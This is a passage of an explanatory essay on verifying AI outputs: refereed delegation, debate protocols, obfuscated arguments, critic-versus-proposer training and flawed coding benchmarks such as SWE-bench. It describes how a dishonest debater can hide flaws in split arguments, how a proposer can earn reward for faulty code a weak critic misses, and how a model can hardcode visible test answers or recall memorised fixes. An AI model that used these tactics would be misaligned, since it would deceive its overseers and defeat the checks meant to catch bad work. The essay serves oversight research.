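| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,288 to 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,360 to 786,432 | 131,072 |
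| 4 | 720,896 | No | 655,360 to 720,896 | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | No | 700,000 to 700,001 | 1 |

The client then runs one step from the state that both companies accept, and any company whose result differs from the client's is wrong. A dishonest company can invent intermediate states, but this only changes which step is disputed. It claims to have gone from a true state to a false one, so at least one step in between must be false.

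A machine's state can fill many gigabytes, so the companies send a hash of it, a short value that nobody can feasibly produce from different data. The client needs actual data only for the last step.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, prove that a client who uses several servers in this way gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. A majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The method dates from their earlier conference paper, *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). They also built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers.

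Persuasion plays no part in this debate. The opponent also runs the program and answers each of the client's questions, and the verdict depends on one step that anyone can repeat.

### Disputes about training runs and blockchains

*Verde* adapts the method to machine learning. A referee, who may be the client, compares hashes of two trainers' saved checkpoints to find the first training step where they differ. A second comparison within that step finds the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, that gave different results. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

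Arun and colleagues use several checkpoints in each round to narrow down the disputed stretch of training, rather than halving it, because sending a batch of hashes is quicker than going through many rounds. With 20 checkpoints per round, the trainers rerun less than 6% of the training to resolve a dispute. With 100, they rerun less than 1.1%, but the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model then take up a few terabytes.

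Repeatability was a harder problem. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes to 1. Because different chips add in different orders, two honest trainers can get different results, and the referee may conclude that one of them cheated. The researchers wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on one Nvidia chip and 374% longer on a less powerful one.

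Even so, the whole procedure takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, compared with 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the referee will accept a false result if every trainer is dishonest. The client therefore has to choose trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a faulty data centre.

Blockchains use the same idea to avoid having every computer in a network repeat every calculation. In systems such as TrueBit, Arbitrum and Optimism, a result stands unless someone disputes it. Arun and colleagues trace these systems back to refereed delegation. The referee can be a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives protocols of this kind for two or more servers and proves them secure.

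### Why one prover is not enough when people are part of the computation

Some computations include steps that no program can carry out. For example, a system that drafts contracts may depend on whether a reader would find a sentence clear. Complexity theorists model such a step as a query to an oracle, which answers immediately but cannot be inspected. The oracle can represent human judgement, a web search or a sensor reading.

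Without oracles, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of a wide range of claims. The theorem IP = PSPACE covers every computation whose memory use is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. By questioning one prover, a verifier can check such a computation in polynomial time, even if running it would take exponentially long. The PCP theorem provides a way to encode solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time, so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a reasonable chance of catching a false one.

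The proofs of both theorems turn the computation into algebra. For example, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes the product xy. The verifier can treat the whole computation as a set of polynomials and test them at random points, including values other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a lie about a single step shows up at almost every point.

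An oracle has no formula to convert. Its answer to one question may be unrelated to its answer to the next, so a lie about one answer can't be detected from the others. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that both theorems are false once computations can query an oracle.

Suppose a contract of 10,000 sentences is acceptable only if every sentence is, and one sentence has a misplaced comma that changes its meaning. Such errors have cost companies and governments millions. If a single prover vouches for the contract and the verifier has people read 100 randomly chosen sentences, they have a 1% chance of seeing the bad one. An opponent who has read the contract can point to it, and the verifier then needs only one human judgement.

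Halving also works with an oracle, because it doesn't depend on how any step is computed. If the last disputed step is an oracle query, the verifier asks the oracle.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turn this advantage into a set of theorems. Debater A claims that the answer to a question is yes, debater B disputes it, and a verifier V accepts or rejects A's claim. A debate protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

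- Completeness: if the answer is yes, an honest A gets V to accept with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability that V accepts down to at most s, whatever A does.

Here c must be more than one half and s less than one half. If nothing in the computation is random, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

In doubly efficient debate, the honest debaters do close to the amount of work the computation itself requires, and the verifier does far less. The honest side is limited to a polynomial amount of computing power, while the dishonest side may have an unlimited amount. The theory in the 2018 debate proposal gave both sides unlimited power, so defending the truth could take far more work than defending a lie.

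The debate is about the transcript of the computation, a string with one bit for each step, in which the last bit is the answer. Each bit depends on only a few others. For an ordinary step their number is fixed, and for an oracle query it is the length of the question. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. A writes out the transcript.
2. B names one step that A supposedly got wrong, and the bits on which it depends.
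3. V reads those bits, carries out the step, and accepts A's claim if A's bit was right.

If A's transcript is correct, any step B names will pass. If the answer is false, at least one bit in the transcript doesn't follow from the bits it depends on, and an honest B can find it by running the computation. V queries the oracle at most once.

This protocol requires cross-examination, in which a debater or the verifier can question separate copies of either debater that cannot communicate with each other. With language models, the organisers can question a copy that has no record of the debate, so a dishonest debater can't adjust its story to fit the objection. The verifier also doesn't have to read the whole transcript.

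Theorem 5.1 of the paper covers debates without cross-examination and uses halving. A states what the machine's memory should contain halfway through, B says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until one step is left. For a computation that takes T steps and S bits of memory, the theorem gives these bounds, where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of":

- each honest debater needs O(T log T) time;
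- the verifier needs O(S log T) time;
- the verifier makes O(1) oracle queries, a number that does not grow with the computation.

The verifier's bound comes from checking S bits in each of about log T rounds. For the program of 1,048,576 steps, with 10,000 bits of memory, V reads 20 midpoints, or about 200,000 bits, then runs one step. An honest B runs at most about two million steps, since each round requires half as many as the one before. But if the program used a million bits of memory, V would have to read 20 million bits, and rerunning the program would be quicker. Cross-examination removes this problem by replacing S in the verifier's bound with the length of one oracle query. The hashes in refereed delegation serve the same purpose, though they protect only against cheats who can't break the hash.

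### When the oracle's answers vary

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to a random oracle, which answers each question "yes" with some probability. A states the probability that each bit of the transcript is 1, one step at a time, because there is no longer a single true version to write out.

The debaters then draw the bit together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two, drop any whole part, and set the bit to 1 if the result is no larger than A's probability. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't influence the draw. B can stop the debate at any step by disputing A's probability. V then asks the oracle that question many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's probability. If B never objects, V accepts the last bit as the answer.

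The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement. A leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If B objects, raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

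Small errors are a new danger here. If A misstates each of a million probabilities by one part in a million, no single error is large enough to detect, but together they may reverse the answer. The theorem accounts for this with a number K, which measures how sensitive the computation is to such errors. If every probability in the oracle shifts by no more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. K is about 1 for a program that queries the oracle once and reports the answer, but it can be about a million for a program that needs a million yes answers in a row.

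The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of repeated debates can raise this as high as desired. The number of oracle queries grows with K², so the verifier saves no work once K reaches the square root of the number of steps. For a computation of a million steps, that happens when K is 1,000.

A constant number of queries can still be large. In the published proof, V asks the disputed question 192 × d² × ln 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. When K is 1, this comes to about 20 million human answers. Proofs like this seldom aim for small constants, and the version that the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean uses different ones. The theorem shows how the number of human answers grows with K, but it isn't suitable for budgeting for human raters.

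It also assumes the debaters can predict the judge's answers very accurately and that those answers are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when some of the answers are wrong.

### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, proper incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth. They look for computations with oracles that a single prover can justify. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method can do this for every computation with oracles, but Chen and colleagues found two kinds for which one prover is enough.

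The first kind tolerates some wrong answers from the oracle. A computation is called ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the simplest protocol for this case, the prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a hash of the record. It then gives a cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the claimed result. This proof doesn't involve the oracle, because the recorded answers are now ordinary data. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle those questions.

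Suppose ε is 1%, so wrong answers can change the result only if they make up more than 1% of the record. The verifier then checks 200 answers, whether the record contains ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1% are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 13%, and a second batch cuts this to less than 2%.

The question of whether most product reviews in a large set are positive is robust in this sense, unless the reviews are almost evenly split. The question about the contract with the misplaced comma is not robust, because the verdict depends on a single sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

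That remedy isn't enough for a contract. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 sentences, giving 5,000 answers. Three wrong answers about the same sentence can reverse the verdict, so the computation tolerates only two wrong answers, or 0.04% of the total. The protocol would then require 2 ÷ 0.0004 = 5,000 checks, as many as there are answers, although an opponent who knows which sentence is bad still needs only one check.

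In the second kind, the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if a prover substitutes one line for another, a randomly chosen point will almost always reveal it. The same holds for other low-degree polynomials, so the verifier needs only one oracle query. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the verifier must be able to query that polynomial at any point, including points that match no entry in the database. Nobody can ask a human judge about a point between two questions, so this result is more useful for databases than for human judgement.

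Neither method has yet had an experimental test. Chen and colleagues name as a first step finding out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent is useful only if it can find the false step. If the dispute is about a recorded computation, the honest side can rerun it and compare the result with the record. For arguments meant for people, there may be no complete record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a human-checkable version of a computation may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own computation is short. The debaters then have to spell out only the disputed parts, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing how to divide the argument.

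Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* illustrates obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two large prime factors nobody has published. Fast tests show that it isn't prime without revealing a factor. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can split the claim in two, saying that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false, but not which. Anyone who could reliably identify the false half could find a factor by repeating the choice about a thousand times, but no known method can factor RSA-2048 in a reasonable time.

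Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would trouble a real debate, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The honest debater relies on a proof that the fast test is correct, and might convince the judge that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano did run into the problem when people debated physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For every question they studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that looked just like an honest one. In their recipe, the debater argues from a supporting claim that is about 50% likely to be true even if the debater's answer is wrong, and then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument contains false claims that are hard for anyone to locate.

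Honest arguments can look just as fragile. Barnes and Christiano broke two honest physics arguments down into claims, and each had around 30 claims when it was less than half unpacked. If 30 claims are each 99% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 74%. At 96% each, it falls to 29%. A judge would therefore have to distinguish between confidence levels as close as 96% and 99% in each claim to know whether to trust the argument.

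If the argument is short enough for a checker to go through all of it, the debaters can write it out in full and no debate is needed. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out the full argument. A debater who wrote a large change to a program would have to document in full detail why every piece of code works.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into a small number of subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with her argument for that subclaim until they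 reach a subclaim the judge can settle directly.

Alice earns points when Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. If the claim in that round is about what a function returns on some input, a program could give the answer.

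Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and if she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The reviewer can reasonably suspect bugs without finding any. To overcome that suspicion, an honest programmer would supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if some of the tests are poor evidence.

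The soundness theorem generalises this by proving that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average, with computing power comparable to hers. However, "comparable" allows for a large factor, because Bob's work grows with 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice must divide her argument into very few parts at a time.

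An honest Alice has a harder task, because Bob can reject a good argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. She can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to reverse her claim, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being flawed, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing, even if the flaws tend to occur together. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of q, the worst possible value.

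The protocol rejects true but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from false unstable ones. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability using conditional probabilities.

Beth Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is one way to avoid being fooled, but the difficulty she and Christiano had described was how to recognise the honest arguments among them. She did not believe the protocol solved their original examples. She also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She was commenting on the earlier definition of stability. The corrected one allows such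 arguments in principle, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q.

Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar knowledge and computing power, as two copies of the same model would, and that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

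How often true answers have stable arguments, and how often dishonest debaters would find obfuscated ones, are empirical questions. Irving agreed with Barnes on this and added that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem.

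## Unit tests: letting the critic name a failing input

In a debate about a program, the critic can win without finding the faulty line. It only has to name one input on which the program fails, and anyone can then run the program on that input to see. The game has five steps:

1. The proposer writes a program for a stated task.
2. The critic reads the program and names one input.
3. An input validator, itself a small program, confirms that the task allows this input.
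4. The computer runs the proposer's program on the input and compares the output with the expected output.
5. The critic wins if the outputs differ, or if the program crashes or exceeds its limits on time or memory. Otherwise, the proposer wins.

On the website Codeforces, competitive programmers can already "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this with language models. It counts an attack as successful only if the input obeys the problem's rules, a reference solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails on it.

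Some failing inputs are too long for a language model to write out. The critic may need a network with a million points, for example, to show that a program is too slow. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models find failing inputs, therefore asks the model for a program that generates the input and gives that program one minute to run.

### The leap-year example

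Suppose the proposer claims that its program can tell whether any given Gregorian year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. The program checks only for divisibility by 4, so it is right about 1600 and 2000 but wrong about 1700, 1800 and 1900. It gives the wrong answer for 3 of every 400 years.

If a tester draws n years at random, the chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is

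1 − (397 ÷ 400)^n.

| Random tests | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 5 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 398 | 95% |

A critic that knows the century rule needs only the year 1900.

The table also assumes that the tester draws from all years equally. A tester who draws only from 1901 to 2099 will never catch the fault, because the one century year in that range, 2000, was a leap year. The program works correctly for a company whose records all fall in that range. The debaters therefore need to agree on the range of years before they start. If the claim covers every Gregorian year, the critic wins by naming 1900, but if it covers only 1901 to 2099, the input validator should refuse 1900.

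### Who supplies the expected output

A dishonest critic could name 1996, a year the program gets right, and claim that it was not a leap year. To prevent this, something other than the critic has to supply the expected output. Shi and colleagues let their model choose only the input, and a separate program computes the expected output.

That program is usually a reference solution that the organisers already trust. It can supply the expected output for every allowed input, including inputs that nobody thought of beforehand. But any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the checker, and whoever has a reference solution has in one sense already solved the problem. A reference solution is still useful when it is simple but slow and the proposer's program is meant to be fast. For example, a sorting function that repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number is easy to get right, and it can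 check a much faster one on lists of moderate length.

Without a reference, the organisers can state a property that every correct program must have. For example, any 400 consecutive Gregorian years contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty program finds 100, so it must be wrong, even if nobody knows which years it gets wrong. Other properties are less useful. Leap years repeat every 400 years, so a program should give the same answer for 1900 and 2300, but the faulty program passes this check because it is wrong about both years.

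An independently written second implementation is a less conclusive check. If the two programs disagree about 1900, at least one is wrong, but running them does not show which. Someone then has to find out whether 1900 was a leap year, which is much easier than checking whether a whole program is correct. If the programs agree, both may still be missing the century rule, especially if the same language model wrote them.

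When none of these is available, a person can work out the right answer for the input the critic named. The verdict then depends on human judgement again, but only about that one case.

### Training the two sides against each other

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, uses the failing-input game to train language models. Let s be a task, a the program that the proposer writes for it, and c a test that the critic names. R(s, a, c) is 1 if the program passes the test and 0 if it fails. A correct program passes every possible test, so its reward should be the smallest value of R over all tests. Nobody can run all the tests, so the critic searches for one that gives a 0. The training objective is

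max over proposers, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c).

In each game, the proposer scores 1 if the program passes, the critic scores 1 if it fails, and the loser scores 0.

According to the paper, this leads to the same best proposer as checking every test would. That is true if the critic finds a failing test whenever there is one. Against a weaker critic, the proposer can earn rewards for faulty programs when the critic misses the fault. If five random tests decided the verdict, the faulty leap-year program would earn the full reward 96.3% of the time. Against a critic that names a failing century year nine times in ten, it would do so 10% of the time.

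For code, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes eight programs for each problem.
2. The critic reads each program and names inputs on which it might fail, two per program. Its instructions tell it to think through possible bugs first and to leave out the expected output.
3. An external validator, the checker in this game, runs each input through a reference solution and through the proposer's program. If the outputs differ or the program crashes, the program fails.
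4. Training makes the proposer more likely to write programs like those that passed and less likely to write programs like those that failed.
5. Training makes the critic more likely to name inputs that exposed a failure, and less likely to name invalid inputs or ones that the program handled correctly.

Both updates use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The critic keeps learning, so it can adapt when the proposer makes new kinds of mistakes.

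The experiments used a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in its base version and in a version its developers had further trained to follow instructions. The table gives the average of nine benchmark scores. The rival methods used about 22,000 training problems, and *RLAC* used 2,000 of them.

| Training | Base model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| A learned reward model scores each program | 49.1 | 55.3 |
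| A fixed suite of tests scores each program | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| *RLAC* | 53.2 | 56.6 |

*RLAC* also ran only 192,000 tests, compared with about 7.86 million for the fixed suites. This count leaves out the computation the critic used to come up with the tests, which is probably much more than running them takes. The improvement over fixed suites is under one point for both models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the base model scored 28.7 both before and after training.

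In another experiment, the researchers froze the critic while the proposer kept learning. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. Its tests had narrowed to minor variations on earlier ones, which probably explains at least part of the drop. Having fewer errors left to find would also lower the share, but the share for the adaptive critic, which kept training, stayed above 39% even though its proposer ended up slightly better. The proposer trained against the frozen critic solved 92.1% of HumanEval's 164 short programming exercises, and the one trained against the adaptive critic solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems. Because that difference is so small, the detection rates are better evidence than the final scores for keeping the critic in training.

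The expected outputs are the weakest part of the design. The training problems had no reference solutions, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that did well on the existing tests. They report 99.7% accuracy for these solutions, but a language model also wrote the tests, and some were wrong or incomplete. One of the two proposers was trained from the same Qwen model. If the model tends to omit the century rule, its reference solution and its new program will both get 1900 wrong, and a critic that correctly names that year will lose.

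*RLAC* applied the same game to short biographies. The critic picks a claim that is probably false, and the validator confirms that the claim appears in the text, then compares it with Wikipedia. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct. A method that checks every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks (about 439,000 compared with 77,000). But the *RLAC* biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts on average (24.3 compared with 25.1), so part of the gain in accuracy may come from including fewer claims.

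In tests with a smaller model, accuracy depended heavily on the validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. With a working validator and a frozen critic, accuracy rose to 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 for an adaptive critic. But the model achieved this by writing fewer facts, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6.

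### What it means when the critic finds nothing

Shi and colleagues measured how often language models can find a failing input for a program known to be wrong. The programs had passed an existing test suite but failed the competition's official tests. DeepSeek V3.2 found a failing input for 64.8% of them, GPT-5-Mini for 51.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash for 35.7%. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 found one for only 23.8%.

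These rates indicate roughly how reassuring it should be when a critic fails to break a program. Suppose half of all programs are faulty, and the critic never wins against a correct one. If it breaks 64.8% of the faulty programs, 26% of the programs that survive are still faulty. If it breaks only 23.8%, the share is 43%. Newer models should do better, and ordinary faulty programs are probably easier to break, since those in this experiment had already passed a test suite.

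Some faults require a specialised test generator. Many programs compare long texts by their hashes, and a program with a badly chosen hash will treat some different texts as equal. Random inputs almost never expose this fault. Shi and colleagues added a module that computes two different texts with the same hash, and every such program it was tested on failed. These programs made up about 0.4% of submissions.

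### How Wang and colleagues built *CodeContests+*

A fixed test suite uses no critic. Someone chooses the inputs before seeing the program, and every program must pass all of them. Competition websites rarely publish their tests, so the older CodeContests collection made new ones by altering existing inputs, which left it with many invalid tests.

For *CodeContests+*, Wang and colleagues had language models write programs that produce and check the tests:

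- A generator creates inputs. The model first lists the mistakes that contestants are likely to make, then writes a program and about 20 commands that produce small, large and deliberately awkward cases.
- An input validator checks each case against the rules of the problem. If a case breaks a rule, the validator reports which one, and the model corrects the generator.
- A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs.
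- An output checker handles problems with more than one right answer. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do some tasks, where certain tasks must come before others. Ten tasks with no such restrictions have more than three million valid orders, so the checker tests whether the submitted order obeys the restrictions and doesn't compare it with a stored answer.

The validator can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which it should accept. This exposes validators that are too strict, but they had no automatic way to find ones that fail to check a rule.

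Two other groups have since measured how often the finished tests give the wrong verdict. The table shows their results converted into rates of false rejection and false acceptance.

| Tests | Measured by | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeContests+*, about 25 per problem | *CodeContests-O* | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| *CodeContests+*, about 97 per problem | *CodeContests-O* | 16.2% | 10.7% |
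| *CodeContests+*, problems judged by comparing outputs | Shi and colleagues | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| The same, with targeted inputs added | Shi and colleagues | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The two groups roughly agree about false acceptances but not about false rejections. Shi and colleagues used only C++ programs, copied the compiler settings of Codeforces, and removed invalid tests beforehand. *CodeContests-O* ran the whole collection of about 11 million solutions in a general-purpose testing environment. A correct program can fail under a different compiler or on a slower machine, so the environment may explain part of the disagreement about false rejections.

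The first two rows show the downside of adding tests. A program has to pass every test, so an additional test can reject more programs, whether wrong or right, but can never reverse an earlier rejection. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, independently of the others, 25 tests would reject 2.5% of correct programs and 97 would reject 9.2%.

Inputs aimed at particular programs did much better, cutting false acceptances from 14.3% to 3.7% while barely changing false rejections. But Shi and colleagues made these inputs by attacking submissions from the same collection, so they may be less effective against mistakes absent from it. Some debate experiments use *CodeContests+* to decide whether the judge was right, and in those experiments an error in the tests looks like an error by the judge.

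### Tests that reject correct programs

Competition problems specify exactly what a program should do, but requests to change ordinary software are usually less precise. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its problems from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was at the time, and has to write a patch (a change to the code) that fixes the problem. The model doesn't see the tests, which come from the patch written by the project's developers. Some tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

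The developers wrote these tests to check their own patch, which may be only one of many ways to fix the issue. OpenAI had tried to remove unfair problems in 2024, when experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4%:

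- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One problem asks a tool that draws diagrams of code to take account of type hints, notes about what kind of value a variable holds. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A correct patch that gives the function another name fails before the tests have examined anything it does.
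- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one case the developers' patch had fixed three separate issues with a mathematical function. The problem describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- In the remaining 5.1%, the engineers found other flaws.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the share of flawed problems among the other 362 is probably much lower. Even if none of those 362 were flawed, about 16% of the benchmark would be.

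OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 as broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249.

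The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither would have found a broken task that the filter missed.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified by trying to write stronger ones. They collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked AI coding systems, all of them patches that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to add tests to the same benchmark, had rejected only 105 patches, so a low count of wrong patches may just mean that the search was not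 thorough.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of an incomplete fix in Django, a framework for building websites. The patch changes how the function `escape` converts special characters, but omits the matching change needed in `urlize`, a function that turns web addresses into links and relies on the old behaviour. The patch still passes because the developers' tests check only the output of `escape`.

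A patch can also be wrong because it includes faulty changes that the fix didn't need. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports this cause for 36.4% of the patches it found to be certainly wrong. It recommends running all of a project's tests by default, since a change in one place may break something elsewhere.

Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. When Yu and colleagues checked their own tests, they found that 53 of the 500 problems had tests that required details of the developers' patch, the same fault that OpenAI had found in the original tests. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving out those 53 problems lowers the figure to 15.2%.

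Even a corrected test can be disputed. One Django issue is a request for a new way of passing a password to a database program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, because the new method accepts only text. The original tests use only text passwords. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password stored as a number. In that test 25 patches failed, and Yu and colleagues consider those patches wrong. But the report of the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numerical passwords, so someone could reasonably object that the test checks for something nobody asked for. More testing can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the specification requires.

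### Hardening a test suite

Hidden tests catch programs that fit only the visible examples. A proposer with access to tests for 1996, 2000 and 2023 can write a program that stores the answers for those three years. That program fails when hidden tests use other years. The organisers also need to prevent the proposer from accessing the test files.

Tests don't stay hidden once someone publishes them. OpenAI checked three models from different companies and found that each could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. The failing-input game is less exposed to memorization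 because the critic chooses its input after the proposer has written the program.

Without input validation, correct programs would fail on tests that break the rules of the task. Validation also stops a critic from winning the game with nonsense, such as a year written in letters. To strengthen their validators, Shi and colleagues had a model try to get forbidden inputs accepted and unusual but legal ones, such as the smallest and largest allowed values, rejected. They strengthened the output checkers similarly, using wrong answers that looked right and right answers that looked odd. Fewer than 5% of cases needed a human expert, mostly hard problems whose rules are difficult to check. For example, a problem might guarantee that a network contains a route through every point exactly once, and there is no known fast, general method for confirming that.

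Removing invalid tests can make a suite look worse. On problems with several right answers, the share of wrong programs that *CodeContests+* rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08% after the removal, because some wrong programs had been failing only on inputs they should never have received.

In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that the program should have, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that violates it. This catches faults on inputs that nobody wrote down, without needing an expected output for each one. Hypothesis, the Python tool that Hatfield-Dodds maintains, also simplifies a failing input as far as it can, so a failure on a list of 500 numbers may shrink to one on a list of two. Results depend mostly on the choice of property. For example, checking that a random stretch of 400 years contains 97 leap years will catch the faulty program on the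 first attempt, but checking that the answers repeat every 400 years will never catch it, because the faulty answers repeat too.

Mutation testing finds gaps in a test suite. The tester makes a small change to a correct program, such as deleting the century rule from a leap-year function, and runs the suite on the altered version, called the mutant. If the mutant passes, the suite has no test for that rule, and someone can add a test for the year 1900.

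Mutation testing finds gaps that counting executed lines misses. For example, a single test with the year 1996 runs every line of a leap-year program that checks only for divisibility by 4, and the program passes despite the bug. Yu and colleagues found the same effect across 500 problems. Their first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of them. Adding tests for lines that the batch had not run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251.

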